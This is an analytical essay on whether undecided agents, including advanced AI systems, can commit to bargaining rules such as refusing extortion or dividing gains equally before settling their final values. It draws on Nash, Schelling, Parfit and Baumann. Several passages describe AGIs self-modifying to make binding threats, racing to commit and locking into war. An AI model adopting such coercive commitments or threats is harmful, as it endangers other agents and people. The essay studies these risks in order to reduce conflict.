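# Committing to bargaining rules before settling final values

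## Why undecided agents may bargain badly, and the proposed remedy

An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake. An agent that is still choosing among several candidates for these values may bargain badly against rivals who know exactly what they want and have already committed to firm demands. The agent may be a person, an institution, a civilization or an advanced AI system. The proposed remedy is to adopt a bargaining policy now, meaning a rule for responding to offers, demands, threats and commitments, and to keep deliberating about final values while following that policy. Proposed rules include refusing extortion, dividing gains by a fair formula and matching what rivals do.

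Most of the underlying theory comes from 1950s economics. Its application to undecided agents is newer and far less developed, and much of it is in informal exchanges between researchers who worry about conflict between AI systems.

### The bargaining problem

Two parties have a bargaining problem when they can both gain by cooperating and there is more than one way to do it. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines the problem with a set S and a point s. S contains a point (x₁, x₂) for each feasible agreement, where x₁ and x₂ are the utilities the two players would get from it. (A utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome.) The point s = (s₁, s₂) gives their utilities if they agree on nothing. Roth calls it the status quo, though the more common name is the disagreement point. The problem is only interesting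 if some agreement gives both players more than s does.

The mathematician John Nash set up the problem in this form in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). In his example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, so they can only swap. Nash assigns each object a utility for each man. If Bill gives up everything except the box and Jack gives up everything except the hat, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale. If Jack gives up the hat as well, the gains are 14 and 3. If Bill adds the box instead, they are 8 and 6. Both men do better under any of these swaps than at the disagreement point, where both gain nothing, but Bill prefers the second and Jack the third. Nash's formula selects the first. It is the best known bargaining solution, which is a formula that picks one agreement out of all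 the feasible ones.

The formula rests on several idealizations, including Nash's assumptions that each party "can accurately compare his desires for various things" and fully knows the other's preferences. An undecided agent fails the first condition, so its rivals can hardly meet the second. Suppose we change the example so that Bill hasn't decided whether writing matters to him, and the pen may be worth 10 to him or only 1. The first swap is safe, since he gains either 12 or 3. But if Jack demands the box too, Bill either gains 8 or loses 1, so he no longer knows whether accepting is better than walking away.

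### Commitment as bargaining power

However, people who know their preferences perfectly still haggle. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) considered a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and a seller who knows this. Both would rather trade than not at any price within some range. At each of those prices, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it. Schelling sought to explain the outcome through the bargainers' tactics, particularly the "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

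Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Since he would now rather not buy than pay more, the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house, and the buyer gets his price.

Such a step is a commitment because it rules out a later choice or makes that choice worse for the agent, so that others can rely on the commitment. It works only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes the agent will be able and willing to act as it said. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must choose whether to swerve. The numbers below are arbitrary except for their order, which defines the game. Driver A's payoff comes first.

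| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A drives straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. With these payoffs, A should drive straight only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that B will swerve, and the same holds for B. If A removes his own option to swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where B can see it, B knows that A will drive straight. B must then choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for driving straight, so B swerves and A wins.

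Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. There, the first firm offer wins and ends the bargaining. But if the parties have to negotiate by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. He also noticed that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter him from committing.

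### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, asked what happens when highly capable agents all understand this logic. His argument concerns consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how their present options came about. If a rival has rigged the situation by an earlier commitment, such an agent treats the rigging as a fact about the world and makes the best of it. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards for this reason, and bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. In ordinary life, reputation restrains both tendencies, because a child who hands over his lunch money today invites the same demand tomorrow. Reputation no longer restrains them when the stakes are high enough or when it counts for little.

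Among agents like these, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do, so each wants to be first. This creates a commitment race, in which agents bind themselves before they have thought enough about which commitments to make.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the others' commitments, whatever the clock time. Each agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so an agent that studies its rivals carefully before committing has made itself second, even if it acts days before they do. Learning normally can't hurt an agent, since it can ignore what it has learned. Here learning does hurt, because the agent cannot ignore a commitment it knows about as long as it chooses by consequences alone.

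The payoffs in the table above give a rough measure of how tempting it is to commit. Suppose A must decide whether to throw out his wheel without knowing whether B has already done so. If B has not, A gets +1 instead of the 0 that both would get by swerving, a gain of 1. If B has, A gets −10 instead of −1, a loss of 9. A therefore does better on average by committing whenever he thinks the chance that B has already committed is below one in ten. B can reason the same way, so the decision to commit in ignorance is itself a game of Chicken, played one step earlier. If both drivers judge the risk acceptable, they crash.

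Kokotajlo's example involves two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities). Each thinks briefly about game theory and then alters itself to punish anyone who bullies it, but they adopt slightly different formulas for what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they are locked into war.

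Schelling's mechanism is sound for agents that fit the description, but Kokotajlo's added claim about the future has less support. He answers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among humans by arguing that an AGI could make a devastating commitment simply by changing its code, that others would find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against. These conjectures are reasonable, but no model or data supports them. He calls his claims "weakly held" and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. The narrow definition also excludes agents that care how their options came about and refuse to reward those who rigged them. Such agents do not yield in the same way, and the remedy makes use of this.

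### Why leave values open at all

The agents in Kokotajlo's post are ignorant of game theory and of other agents, not of their own ends. But the race puts the same pressure on any slow thinking, and some people think it would be wise to think slowly about ends. One proposal is that humanity, once it is reasonably safe, should spend a long period reflecting on what is worth pursuing before it does anything irreversible with its resources. Another is to build AI systems that defer to an unfinished process of human deliberation, and so act for values nobody can yet write down. Both aim to avoid a mistake about final values, which might be very large and impossible to undo.

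Rivals with fixed aims could benefit from the delay. Suppose one civilization spends a century reflecting on its values while a neighbour that wants only to expand claims nine tenths of the unclaimed territory and binds itself to fight anyone who disputes the claim. When the first civilization finishes reflecting, it can accept the remaining tenth or go to war. By then it might have excellent values but few resources to act on them.

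It is less clear that the civilization lost the territory because its values were open. A neighbour could have done the same to a civilization that had settled its values completely but had not committed to anything. Being unable to concede can even be a strength. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent, whatever the board might have decided had it been in session. A civilization whose delegates have no authority to concede anything until the reflection ends would be in a similar position, provided its rivals knew this before they made their own commitments.

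### The remedy in its early form

Jesse Clifton, a researcher on bargaining between AI systems, suggested an early version of the remedy in the comments on Kokotajlo's post (his side of the exchange is preserved in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*). He proposed separating two problems that the commitment race combines. The first is choosing between rival ways of dividing the gains, which game theorists call equilibrium selection. The second is the need to think more, at least where that means improving one's picture of the world. An agent could deal with the second through a conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side does or has committed to. It would commit now to a procedure for meeting a future bargaining partner, in which the two agree on a world-model by some protocol, using whatever they believe at that time, and then apply a bargaining solution to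 that model.

The agent would thus commit early and still be able to use information it learns later. Clifton saw that this leaves gaps. The agent still has to decide which bargaining solutions to accept, which is the equilibrium selection problem again. It also has to decide which protocols to accept, and a future partner may propose a good one that the agent had never considered.

Kokotajlo told Clifton that the commitment seemed "maybe a reasonable" one, but he had many questions about the details. He thought the rule would need to be flexible enough to work with agents that use somewhat different protocols, and he asked what should happen with an agent that is otherwise cooperative but does not want to agree on a world-model. He also wanted a stronger reason to think that this commitment was safe, because several others had looked good to him in the past and had turned out to be dangerous.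 In the post itself, he writes that he once resolved to be updateless, that is, to follow whatever policy looked best from an earlier standpoint even when later information made it look worse, and that he is now glad he could not actually bind himself.

Clifton agreed that the details were unclear and offered an amendment. An agent with a trusted "deliberation module", a part that generates and examines arguments in an open-ended way, could commit to using the protocol unless the other side gives reasons that convince the module otherwise. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that the module was not itself a coward or a bully. It should reason about universal principles and Schelling points (options that stand out to both sides without communication), not about which answer would have the best expected outcome. Otherwise a rival could commit to something nasty, point this out to the module, and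 receive an exception.

Even with that condition, the amendment leaves an agent open to a tactic that Schelling had described decades earlier as casuistry. A skilled negotiator can sometimes undo an opponent's commitment by arguing that it does not really apply to the case at hand. An agent that advertises a module for hearing such arguments shows its rivals where to direct their efforts. Clifton did not claim to have solved this, but he thought someone should at least try to formalize such commitments and find out what they guarantee.

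His proposal also falls short for an undecided agent because it leaves only beliefs about the world to be filled in later. A bargaining solution also takes the parties' utilities as inputs, and those depend on what they value, so the commitment would have to let values be filled in later too.

### Four premises

Extended in this way, and widened to cover other rules besides fair division, the remedy is an argument with four premises:

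1. An undecided agent's disadvantage comes from its lack of commitments and not from its lack of settled values.
2. An agent can state useful bargaining rules without knowing its final values.
3. Rivals can find such rules credible while the agent's values remain under revision.
4. Together the rules remove most of the disadvantage.

The house sale supports the first premise. The buyer and seller fully know each other's preferences, yet the one who commits first still takes most of the gain. The example of Bill and the pen counts against the premise. Nobody has committed to anything, but Bill still cannot tell a good swap from a bad one. So the premise is probably true of one part of the disadvantage and false of another, and the relative size of the two parts matters a great deal.

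The second has a familiar precedent. Schelling points out that a union can commit itself to a principle, such as profit sharing or cost-of-living increases, which then yields a wage figure. The union can hold firm to the rule before anyone has worked out the figure. But a union with no idea of what its members want cannot choose a sensible rule, and an undecided agent may be closer to that position.

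The same precedent partly supports the third premise. Schelling thought that convincing commitments usually have to rest on some rationale, because the other side can ask why a bare number such as $2.07½ should not be $2.02¼. An agent that can only commit to principles is therefore not obviously at a disadvantage. But while both sides can look up a rationale like the cost of living, only the agent can report what its reflection has concluded, and a rival may suspect that the conclusions will be whatever suits the agent's bargaining position.

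The fourth premise would remain in doubt even if the other three were secure. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, asks why two AI bargainers might settle on incompatible demands even if they can make fully credible conditional commitments and have overcome the problem of private information. The group thinks that "equilibrium selection" names the difficulty without really explaining it, and that researchers need a mechanical account of how such agents miscoordinate. If these agents can still fail to agree, an undecided agent that has found good rules and persuaded everyone that it will keep them may still end up in a fight with a rival that has done the same.

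## Which rules can be fixed while values stay open

The second premise is that an agent can state useful bargaining rules before it knows its final values. This is true of only some rules. To tell which, we need to define "bargaining policy" more exactly.

### Values as an input

We can write a bargaining policy as a function π(o, c, v) = r, where o is the offer on the table and any threat attached to it, c is the list of commitments the agent has seen others make, v is the agent's current statement of its values, and r is its response, such as accepting, refusing, making a counter-offer or retaliating. The agent fixes π now but can replace v as it deliberates. It can leave v blank, fill in a utility function, or list several candidates with a weight for each.

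Game theory already has a similar concept, the strategy, which is a complete plan of what a player will do in every situation that may arise. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that this concept is enough to represent the plans of ideal agents, but that for agents with limited reasoning ability, constructing the decision problem matters as much as finding the best move in it. An agent that hasn't settled its final values has not finished constructing its problem. A strategy belongs to a game with known payoffs, but this agent needs a plan that also covers the different things it may turn out to want.

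A value-free rule, such as "Divide the land equally", produces the same response whatever the agent values. The Nash solution is a value-taking rule: it uses the agent's values, v, so its response may change when v does. An agent can still adopt a value-taking rule before settling v, much as Schelling's union could adopt profit sharing before anyone knew the wage.

Other rules are partisan, meaning that the agent would endorse them only if certain candidate values turned out to be right. "Never give up a sacred site" is partisan for an agent that has not decided whether anything is sacred. Yet the agent could apply this rule without consulting v, using only a map of the sites. The bias entered when the agent chose the rule, so we need separate tests for choosing a rule and for applying it.

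The first is applicability: can the agent work out a response while v is still blank?

The other test, acceptance, is whether the agent would adopt the rule in advance, whichever candidate it supposed to be right. For each candidate, we estimate how well things would go, by that candidate's standard, if the agent followed the rule, and compare this with how well they would go if the agent decided case by case. The rule passes if it does at least as well under every candidate. The estimate covers all the offers and threats the agent expects to face, so a rule can pass even if it turns out badly in a particular dispute. We set the bar this low because almost no rule would beat every other rule under every candidate.

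### The 40 per cent offer

Suppose an agent and a rival share 100 square kilometres of forest with no agreed border. Each can use 42, and neither can use the disputed strip of 16. The rival offers the agent 40 per cent of the forest as a permanent settlement. If the agent refuses, the rival will burn a tenth of the forest, spread evenly, leaving each side with 37.8 usable square kilometres. The rival would lose 4.2 square kilometres of its own usable forest, so this is extortion in the sense that carrying out the threat would also hurt the rival.

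The agent has three candidates for its final values: growth, security and preservation. Under growth, more land is always better. Under security, the agent needs 35 square kilometres that nobody will ever dispute, and has no use for more. Under preservation, the forest should stay standing, and who holds it doesn't matter.

To follow the rule "never concede anything because of a threat", the agent has to ask what it would have done if the rival had made the same offer without the threat. If it values growth, it would have kept its 42 and turned down 40, so it refuses. If it values security, it would gladly have swapped an insecure 42 for a permanent 40, so it accepts. The rule's baseline therefore depends on the agent's values. The agent can remove this dependence by choosing a physical baseline, for example by never accepting under threat less land than it could use before the threat. It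 then refuses 40 whatever its values are, because 40 is less than 42.

Under a rule of *equal shares of the resource*, the agent refuses an offer of 40 and proposes 50. It needs no values to do this, but it does need a way to measure the resource. Half the area may hold a third of the timber and most of the rare species, and an agent that doesn't yet know whether it cares about timber or species has no obvious way to choose a measure.

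Under the Nash solution, the agent would look for the division that maximizes its own gain in utility over the disagreement point, multiplied by the rival's gain. While v is blank, one of the two gains can't be calculated, so the rule can't select a division. But the agent can decide in advance whether the disagreement point is 42 each or the 37.8 each that would remain after the fire. Choosing 37.8 would make the threat part of the calculation.

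The rule *match the rival's conduct* has different results depending on which conduct the agent matches. If it matches the offer, it claims 60 square kilometres and leaves the rival 40, so the two sides together claim 120 square kilometres of a forest that covers only 100. If it matches the threat, it also threatens to burn a tenth of the forest. If it matches only actions, it does nothing yet, because the rival has burned nothing. The agent can choose among these versions without knowing its values, provided it measures conduct in land rather than in harm done.

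| Rule | Response to the offer | Applicable with v blank? | Main difficulty with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay because of a threat | Refuse | Yes, with a physical baseline | On preservation, it risks a fire over land the agent doesn't need to own |
| Equal shares | Refuse and propose 50 | Yes, once there is a measure | On security, it risks a fight over land the agent has no use for |
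| Nash solution | None yet | No | Few, since it takes in whichever values the agent settles on |
| Match the rival | Claim 60, threaten a fire, or wait | Yes, once the agent says what it matches | On preservation, matching a fire doubles the loss |

The difficulties in the last column don't always prevent the agent from committing to a rule. Even under preservation, the agent might accept a rule of refusing threats if it expected the rule to prevent enough of them, though how much it loses by each refusal varies greatly with what it values. But the example suggests a trade-off. The rules the agent could use to answer an offer tomorrow are ones it may regret under some candidate values. The Nash solution is easier to accept in advance, but the agent can't use it to answer the offer until deliberation has produced values to put into it.

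The agent can combine the two. While v is blank, it refuses every permanent settlement and offers equal shares for the time being. Once v contains a utility function, it applies the Nash solution to the permanent division. This is still a single policy π that the agent can announce today. It leaves open what the agent should do if the rival will only discuss a permanent settlement.

A rule can easily pass the applicability test if we don't care about acceptance. The agent can follow "Accept any settlement that leaves the forest standing" without knowing v, and would take the 40 per cent at once. This would be a good rule if the agent turned out to value preservation, but if it turned out to value growth, the rule would encourage every neighbour to threaten to burn the forest.

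### Plans that leave something open

Philosophers and legal theorists have long studied commitments that leave some details for later. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people form intentions about the future, rather than deciding as each occasion arises, because deliberation takes time and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Even a partial plan serves these purposes. For example, Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday but has not decided how to get to the airport. The plan already requires him to find a way there, and his other plans limit his options. He is meeting a friend in the afternoon, so he cannot take the afternoon limousine. His wife can already arrange to meet the plane.

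An agent can commit to a bargaining rule that doesn't depend on its final values. If it commits to equal shares of a forest, for example, it rules out claiming 70 per cent, and a neighbour can plan around that even though neither of them knows yet what the agent will do with its half.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of agent leave different things open. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes agents who settle on an end and postpone the means, such as someone who decides to buy a book but leaves the choice of route and credit card for later. An undecided agent instead fixes how it will bargain before it knows what it is bargaining for. Bratman's defence of sticking to plans also relies on stable ends. He says that people normally don't reconsider an intention unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and when he works out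 how much new information should unsettle a plan, he assumes the agent's intrinsic desires haven't changed. He then judges habits of reconsideration by how well they satisfy the agent's rational desires in the long run. An undecided agent expects its desires to change and has no settled desires by which to judge such habits.

One could try to restore the usual order of choosing ends before means by giving the agent a temporary end, which is to keep enough resources to act on whatever it concludes. The bargaining rule would then be a means to that end. This works only to the extent that the candidate values overlap. It works for growth and security, but less well for preservation, because an agent that burns half a forest to keep its options open can no longer preserve that half.

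### Constitutions and the mast

A constitution looks like a closer match, since it fixes how a society will make decisions and leaves most of the decisions to later politics. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Jon Elster (2000) reports a common view that a people uses a constitution to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. He quotes Spinoza, who compared kings to Ulysses. Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast whatever he said when he heard the Sirens, and kings likewise instruct their judges to enforce the law even against the king.

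In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay in self-criticism, Elster says he once took this comparison more seriously than it deserved. He cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people only ever try to bind others. In the French constitution of 1791, the assembly forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in making this rule, so this was not a case of self-binding. Elster also imagines a majority of 51 per cent that expects to lose its majority and so writes its favourite policy into a constitution that only 67 per cent can amend. He thinks Seip's remark is too extreme, and he counts the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 as an exception because it gave a court the power to strike down parliament's own laws.

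The 51 per cent case also applies to an undecided agent. If the agent currently favours preservation over the other candidates, it may adopt a rule of accepting any settlement that spares the forest, make that rule hard to change, and regard it as neutral procedure. The acceptance test is meant to catch such rules, but the agent runs the test itself, and its current preference may bias the result.

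Unlike an undecided agent, Ulysses also knows that he will think worse later, once he hears the song. His case fits the traditional claim, which Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, that precommitment is a calm decision made to prevent impassioned ones. An agent reflecting on its values expects to think better later, so by precommitting it seems to restrict its own better judgment.

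An agent's later self may be wiser about values and still be in a worse bargaining position, because by then it will have seen a rival's commitments and will be tempted to yield to them. That could justify fixing in advance how it responds to threats while leaving its values open. The two can't be fully separated, since a better understanding of its values could include a better understanding of what it should risk for them.

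### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people agree on an outcome and a modest reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because some obscure plant may yield a medicine. Sunstein extends the idea to people "with uncertainty about their starting-points", and an undecided agent is in much the same situation.

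His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others recommended setting penalties by their deterrent effect, but no evidence linked small differences in punishment to crime prevention. So the commission gave up on a general theory, used the average of past sentences as its guide, and departed from that average where it could give specific reasons.

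An agent could settle on a rule of equal shares in the same way, without deciding which of several reasons for it is the real one. If the agent values growth, the rule protects it from being pressured into taking less. If it values security, the rule offers a line that both sides might respect, and if it values preservation, the rule may mean fewer fires.

Sunstein acknowledges that a rule can be bad even if everyone agrees on what it means, such as a rule that nobody under twenty may work. He also notes that agreement on a general principle can hide disagreement about cases. People who agree that murder is wrong, for example, disagree about abortion. "Divide fairly" is a similar principle. It passes the acceptance test under almost any values, but only because it does not specify how the agent should respond to a 40 per cent offer. The test is useful only for rules specific enough to determine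 a response.

The comparison with courts fails in two other ways. First, the commission could average past sentences, whereas an agent dealing with a new kind of rival may have no precedents. Second, Sunstein argues that losers can live with an incompletely theorized decision because their own theory may still prevail in a later case. A permanent settlement of the forest leaves no later case, so an agent that gives up 60 per cent cannot win that share back if it later concludes that growth was right.

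### The meta-level is not neutral

So far, only the agent's final values have been treated as open, but other questions may be just as open. Some researchers who think about what well-intentioned AI systems should do with great power use the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that affect what we mean by a catastrophic mistake and for which there is no clear objective way to check whether a view is correct. Decision theory is one, and so are the standards for rational belief and for good philosophical argument. If these are unsettled, the agent cannot rely on a bargaining rule chosen by means of them as neutral while it works out its values.

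Decision theory illustrates the objection. Suppose the agent has adopted the rule of refusing threats, it values growth, and the rival threatens the fire anyway. If the agent now chooses by consequences, it gives in, because it prefers 40 square kilometres to 37.8. If it follows an updateless policy, one chosen as best from an earlier standpoint, it refuses. The two approaches give opposite answers even though the agent's values are the same. Both may favour adopting the rule, because an agent that chooses by consequences can see that a rule that deters threats is worth having. They differ on whether to keep the rule once deterrence has failed. Since the acceptance test is based on what the agent would adopt in advance, using it implicitly assumes that the earlier standpoint is the one that counts.

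A vaguer rule has the same problem. An agent might commit to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would have wanted. It then has to define "maximally wise", perhaps as a version that keeps its current range of hypotheses and its current principles for assigning prior probabilities (degrees of belief before seeing the evidence). If the agent later rejects this approach to belief, the commitment still ties it to the old one. An agent can also make a cruder mistake. If it is afraid of fights, it might commit to accepting any offer above 20 per cent, and then learn of a policy that it would have preferred and that would have given it more bargaining power.

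The agent also cannot simply leave these questions to its future self, because that self will reason from the standards it inherits. If those standards are poor, there may be no outside check to reveal the problem.

The objection succeeds against any claim that bargaining rules are philosophically neutral. It weakens the second premise less, because that premise says only that the rules are useful. An agent that adopts no rule and decides each case on its consequences is also taking a position on the disputed questions, and rivals can exploit that position. But the objection does mean that the agent has to run the acceptance test over combinations of values and decision theories, so fewer rules will pass.

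### Rules with a term

A rule can be provisional and still bind for a stated period or class of cases. The agent might announce that for the next twenty years, in disputes over land, it will ignore threats of destruction, propose equal shares, and refuse any permanent division. It can do this without claiming to have found the correct theory of bargaining, because it claims only that the rule is good enough for these disputes and this period, under the values and theories it takes seriously. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, it does less harm because it expires.

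Bratman and colleagues' design for a rational agent offers a model for exceptions. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, so that the agent wastes no time on them. An override lists conditions under which the agent suspends part of a plan and weighs it against a new option, though the agent may still decide to keep the plan. If the override is too sensitive, the agent deliberates as much as it would without plans, but it has to be sensitive enough to catch important changes. In a bargaining policy, the override must also withstand rivals who will try to trigger it on purpose. The discovery of a flaw in the agent's decision theory could therefore be a suitable condition, but the arrival of a larger threat could not, because a rival can make one deliberately.

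Constitutions can separate a rule change from the dispute that prompted it by delaying the change. In Norway, as Elster notes, one parliament proposes an amendment and a later one adopts it. An agent could similarly apply a revised bargaining rule only to disputes that begin after the revision. It would then be less tempted to revise the rule during a dispute, because doing so would gain it nothing in that dispute.

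Stating a term for a rule does not ensure that the rule lasts that long. The Polish constitution of 1791 provided for a review every twenty-five years but stayed in force for only two. A short-lived rule can also have lasting effects. If the agent refuses a threat and the rival burns ten square kilometres, the end of the term does not restore them, and an agent that later settles on preservation will have lost them to a provisional rule. A patient rival can also save its threat for year twenty-one, after the rule has expired. The agent can discourage this by renewing the rule well before it expires, but the more reliably it renews, the less provisional the rule is, and the more it matters whether the philosophy behind it was right.

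## Refusing to yield to extortion

The simplest rule an undecided agent could adopt is never to give in to extortion. The rule seems to require no opinion about what is ultimately valuable, and many people find it attractive out of pride or principle. But as the forest dispute showed, refusing can be far worse under some candidate values than under others, so whether the rule is a good one depends heavily on how many threats it prevents.

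### Threats and warnings

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes warnings from threats. Suppose A tells B that A will do X unless B does Y. Parfit calls this a warning if X would be worse for B but not for A, and a threat if X would be worse for both. A landlord who tells a tenant to sign by Friday or lose the flat to someone who will pay the same rent is giving a warning. If he says he will burn down his uninsured building unless the tenant signs, he is making a threat. The tenant can easily believe the warning, because the landlord loses nothing by acting on it, but it is harder to see why he would ever carry out the threat.

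Parfit imagines people who never act against their own interests and who are transparent, meaning they can't deceive each other. Such a person could gain by turning himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. The others would know this and give in. He could demand the largest share of any joint project, and if his threats were terrible enough, he could enslave the others.

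Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, who always ignores threats, even when he knows this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he would get nothing and then have to carry out a threat that hurts himself.

Parfit illustrates this with two people on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island, and he uses it to make the other work for him. The other then makes himself a transparent threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. One day the owner of the bomb forgets about the change and repeats his usual threat, this time to get a coconut. The other refuses, and the explosion kills them both. (Parfit thinks this refusal is irrational, although it was rational to acquire the disposition that led to it.)

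As Parfit notes, the slave could escape only because the bomber had not already threatened to ignore any such change in him. If the bomber had made that threat, the slave would have died by becoming a threat-ignorer. A threat-ignorer therefore has to adopt his disposition before his rival makes such a threat, so the two are again in a commitment race. The coconut example shows that even a refuser whose disposition is well known must also expect an occasional threat.

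### A demand for $1,000

Tobias Baumann, who studies how conflict could cause suffering on a very large scale, gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and both value each extra dollar as much as the last. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
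|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob considers only this encounter, he should pay whenever he thinks the chance that Alice will press the button is above one in ten. Alice can then exploit him just by seeming slightly unhinged.

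Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses to pay, and she thinks he will pay with probability p. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if 1,000p is greater than 500(1 − p), which means p must be above one third. If Bob can convince her that his probability of paying is below one third, she won't threaten him.

Bob does have to convince Alice that he won't pay, though. Suppose she meets many people like him and can't tell payers from refusers. If 40 per cent of them pay, she makes money by threatening everyone, and each refuser loses everything. The refusers still help other people, because the threats would stop if there were a few more refusers, but they bear the losses themselves. Baumann describes measures against extortion as a public goods problem because most agents would benefit if extortion became harder,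 but each would prefer someone else to do the work.

Bob could also threaten to retaliate. In a variation on the example, he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, a refused threat costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, so making the threat is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he'll pay is above about 71 per cent. Pressing the button also raises Bob's loss to $11,000, so having it protects him only if it prevents most threats.

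Giving in also encourages others to make threats, as Baumann points out, so a demand for $10,000 may in effect cost far more than that. In the original example, ten payments of $1,000 would leave Bob with nothing, just as if Alice had pressed her button on the first day. Ordinary bargaining does not have this effect, since someone who becomes known for closing deals attracts more people with deals to offer.

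Baumann doesn't think that better prediction clearly favours either the threatener or the target. If both are perfectly rational and can read each other's minds, the target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, would never make the threat. But he finds it just as plausible at first sight that the threatener would verifiably commit to carrying out the threat and the target, foreseeing this, would give in. When only one side can predict the other, that side may even do worse, for the same reason that learning about rivals hurts an agent in a commitment race.

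### When refusal pays

We can work out roughly when a known policy of refusal is better than a known policy of paying. Suppose that in a given period others threaten a known payer with probability f and a known refuser with probability f′. The payer always gives up D, the cost of meeting the demand. The refuser pays nothing, but the other side carries out a refused threat with probability q, and this costs the refuser L. On average the payer loses fD per period and the refuser loses f′qL. Refusal is therefore better when

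f′qL < fD.

Suppose a payer faces a threat in half of all periods (f = 0.5) and a refuser in one of every twenty (f′ = 0.05). Suppose also that the threatener carries out half of all refused threats (q = 0.5), and measure losses in units of the demand (D = 1). The payer then loses 0.5 per period and the refuser loses 0.025 × L, so refusing is better only if L is below 20. In Baumann's example the button does ten times as much damage as the demand (L = 10), so Bob should refuse if these probabilities are right.

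L may differ across an undecided agent's candidate values. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy a wetland. Under one candidate, the wetland is useful but replaceable, and L is 5. Under another, its species are irreplaceable and matter for their own sake, so L is 200. Under the first candidate, the agent loses 0.125 per period on average by refusing and 0.5 by paying, so it should refuse. Under the second, it loses 5 by refusing and still 0.5 by paying, so it should pay. The better rule differs between the two candidates even though every probability is the same, so refusal fails the acceptance test from the previous section.

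If the agent tries to settle this by weighting the candidates, and gives the second a weight of w, its expected L is 5 + 195w, which is below 20 only if w is less than 1/13. So a fairly small suspicion that the wetland is irreplaceable would overturn the rule. The calculation also assumes that losing D is equally bad under both candidates. Without some such assumption, the agent can't add up their losses. The inequality doesn't need one when applied to a single candidate, because then only the ratio of L to D matters.

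The second candidate would accept the rule if refusal cut the chance of a threat from 0.5 to below 0.005, while the first needs only a reduction to 0.2. So they disagree partly about whether refusal deters threats well enough, which is an empirical question. An agent that could make its refusal very widely known might satisfy both.

The agent could instead refuse only when L is below 20 times D and pay otherwise, but a rival who knows the rule will threaten something worse or ask for less. Someone who threatens damage of 10 in return for 1 gets nothing, but can ask for 0.4 instead, get paid, and then make another demand. A published threshold protects the agent only from rivals who can't reach it. That is a good reason to make the refusal absolute, although doing so doesn't reduce the loss of the wetland if a rival carries out the threat.

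The threatener also chooses what to threaten. If the agent publishes its list of candidate values, a rival can look for an act that is terrible by the standards of one candidate and easy to carry out. An agent that had settled on the first candidate would be safer, since a rival would gain very little by threatening the wetland. So some of the disadvantage comes from having open values rather than from lacking commitments. One proposed defence is to add a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what the agent cares about.

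### Telling extortion from hard bargaining

So far we've assumed that the agent can recognize extortion. Parfit's definition of a threat is too broad to identify it. In one of his examples, a person says he won't cooperate unless he gets the largest share. Refusing to cooperate is worse for both sides, so it counts as a threat. By the same standard, a seller who won't lower his price is making a threat if he would still have benefited from selling for less. An agent that ignored every threat of this kind could never respond to a firm price, even a reasonable one.

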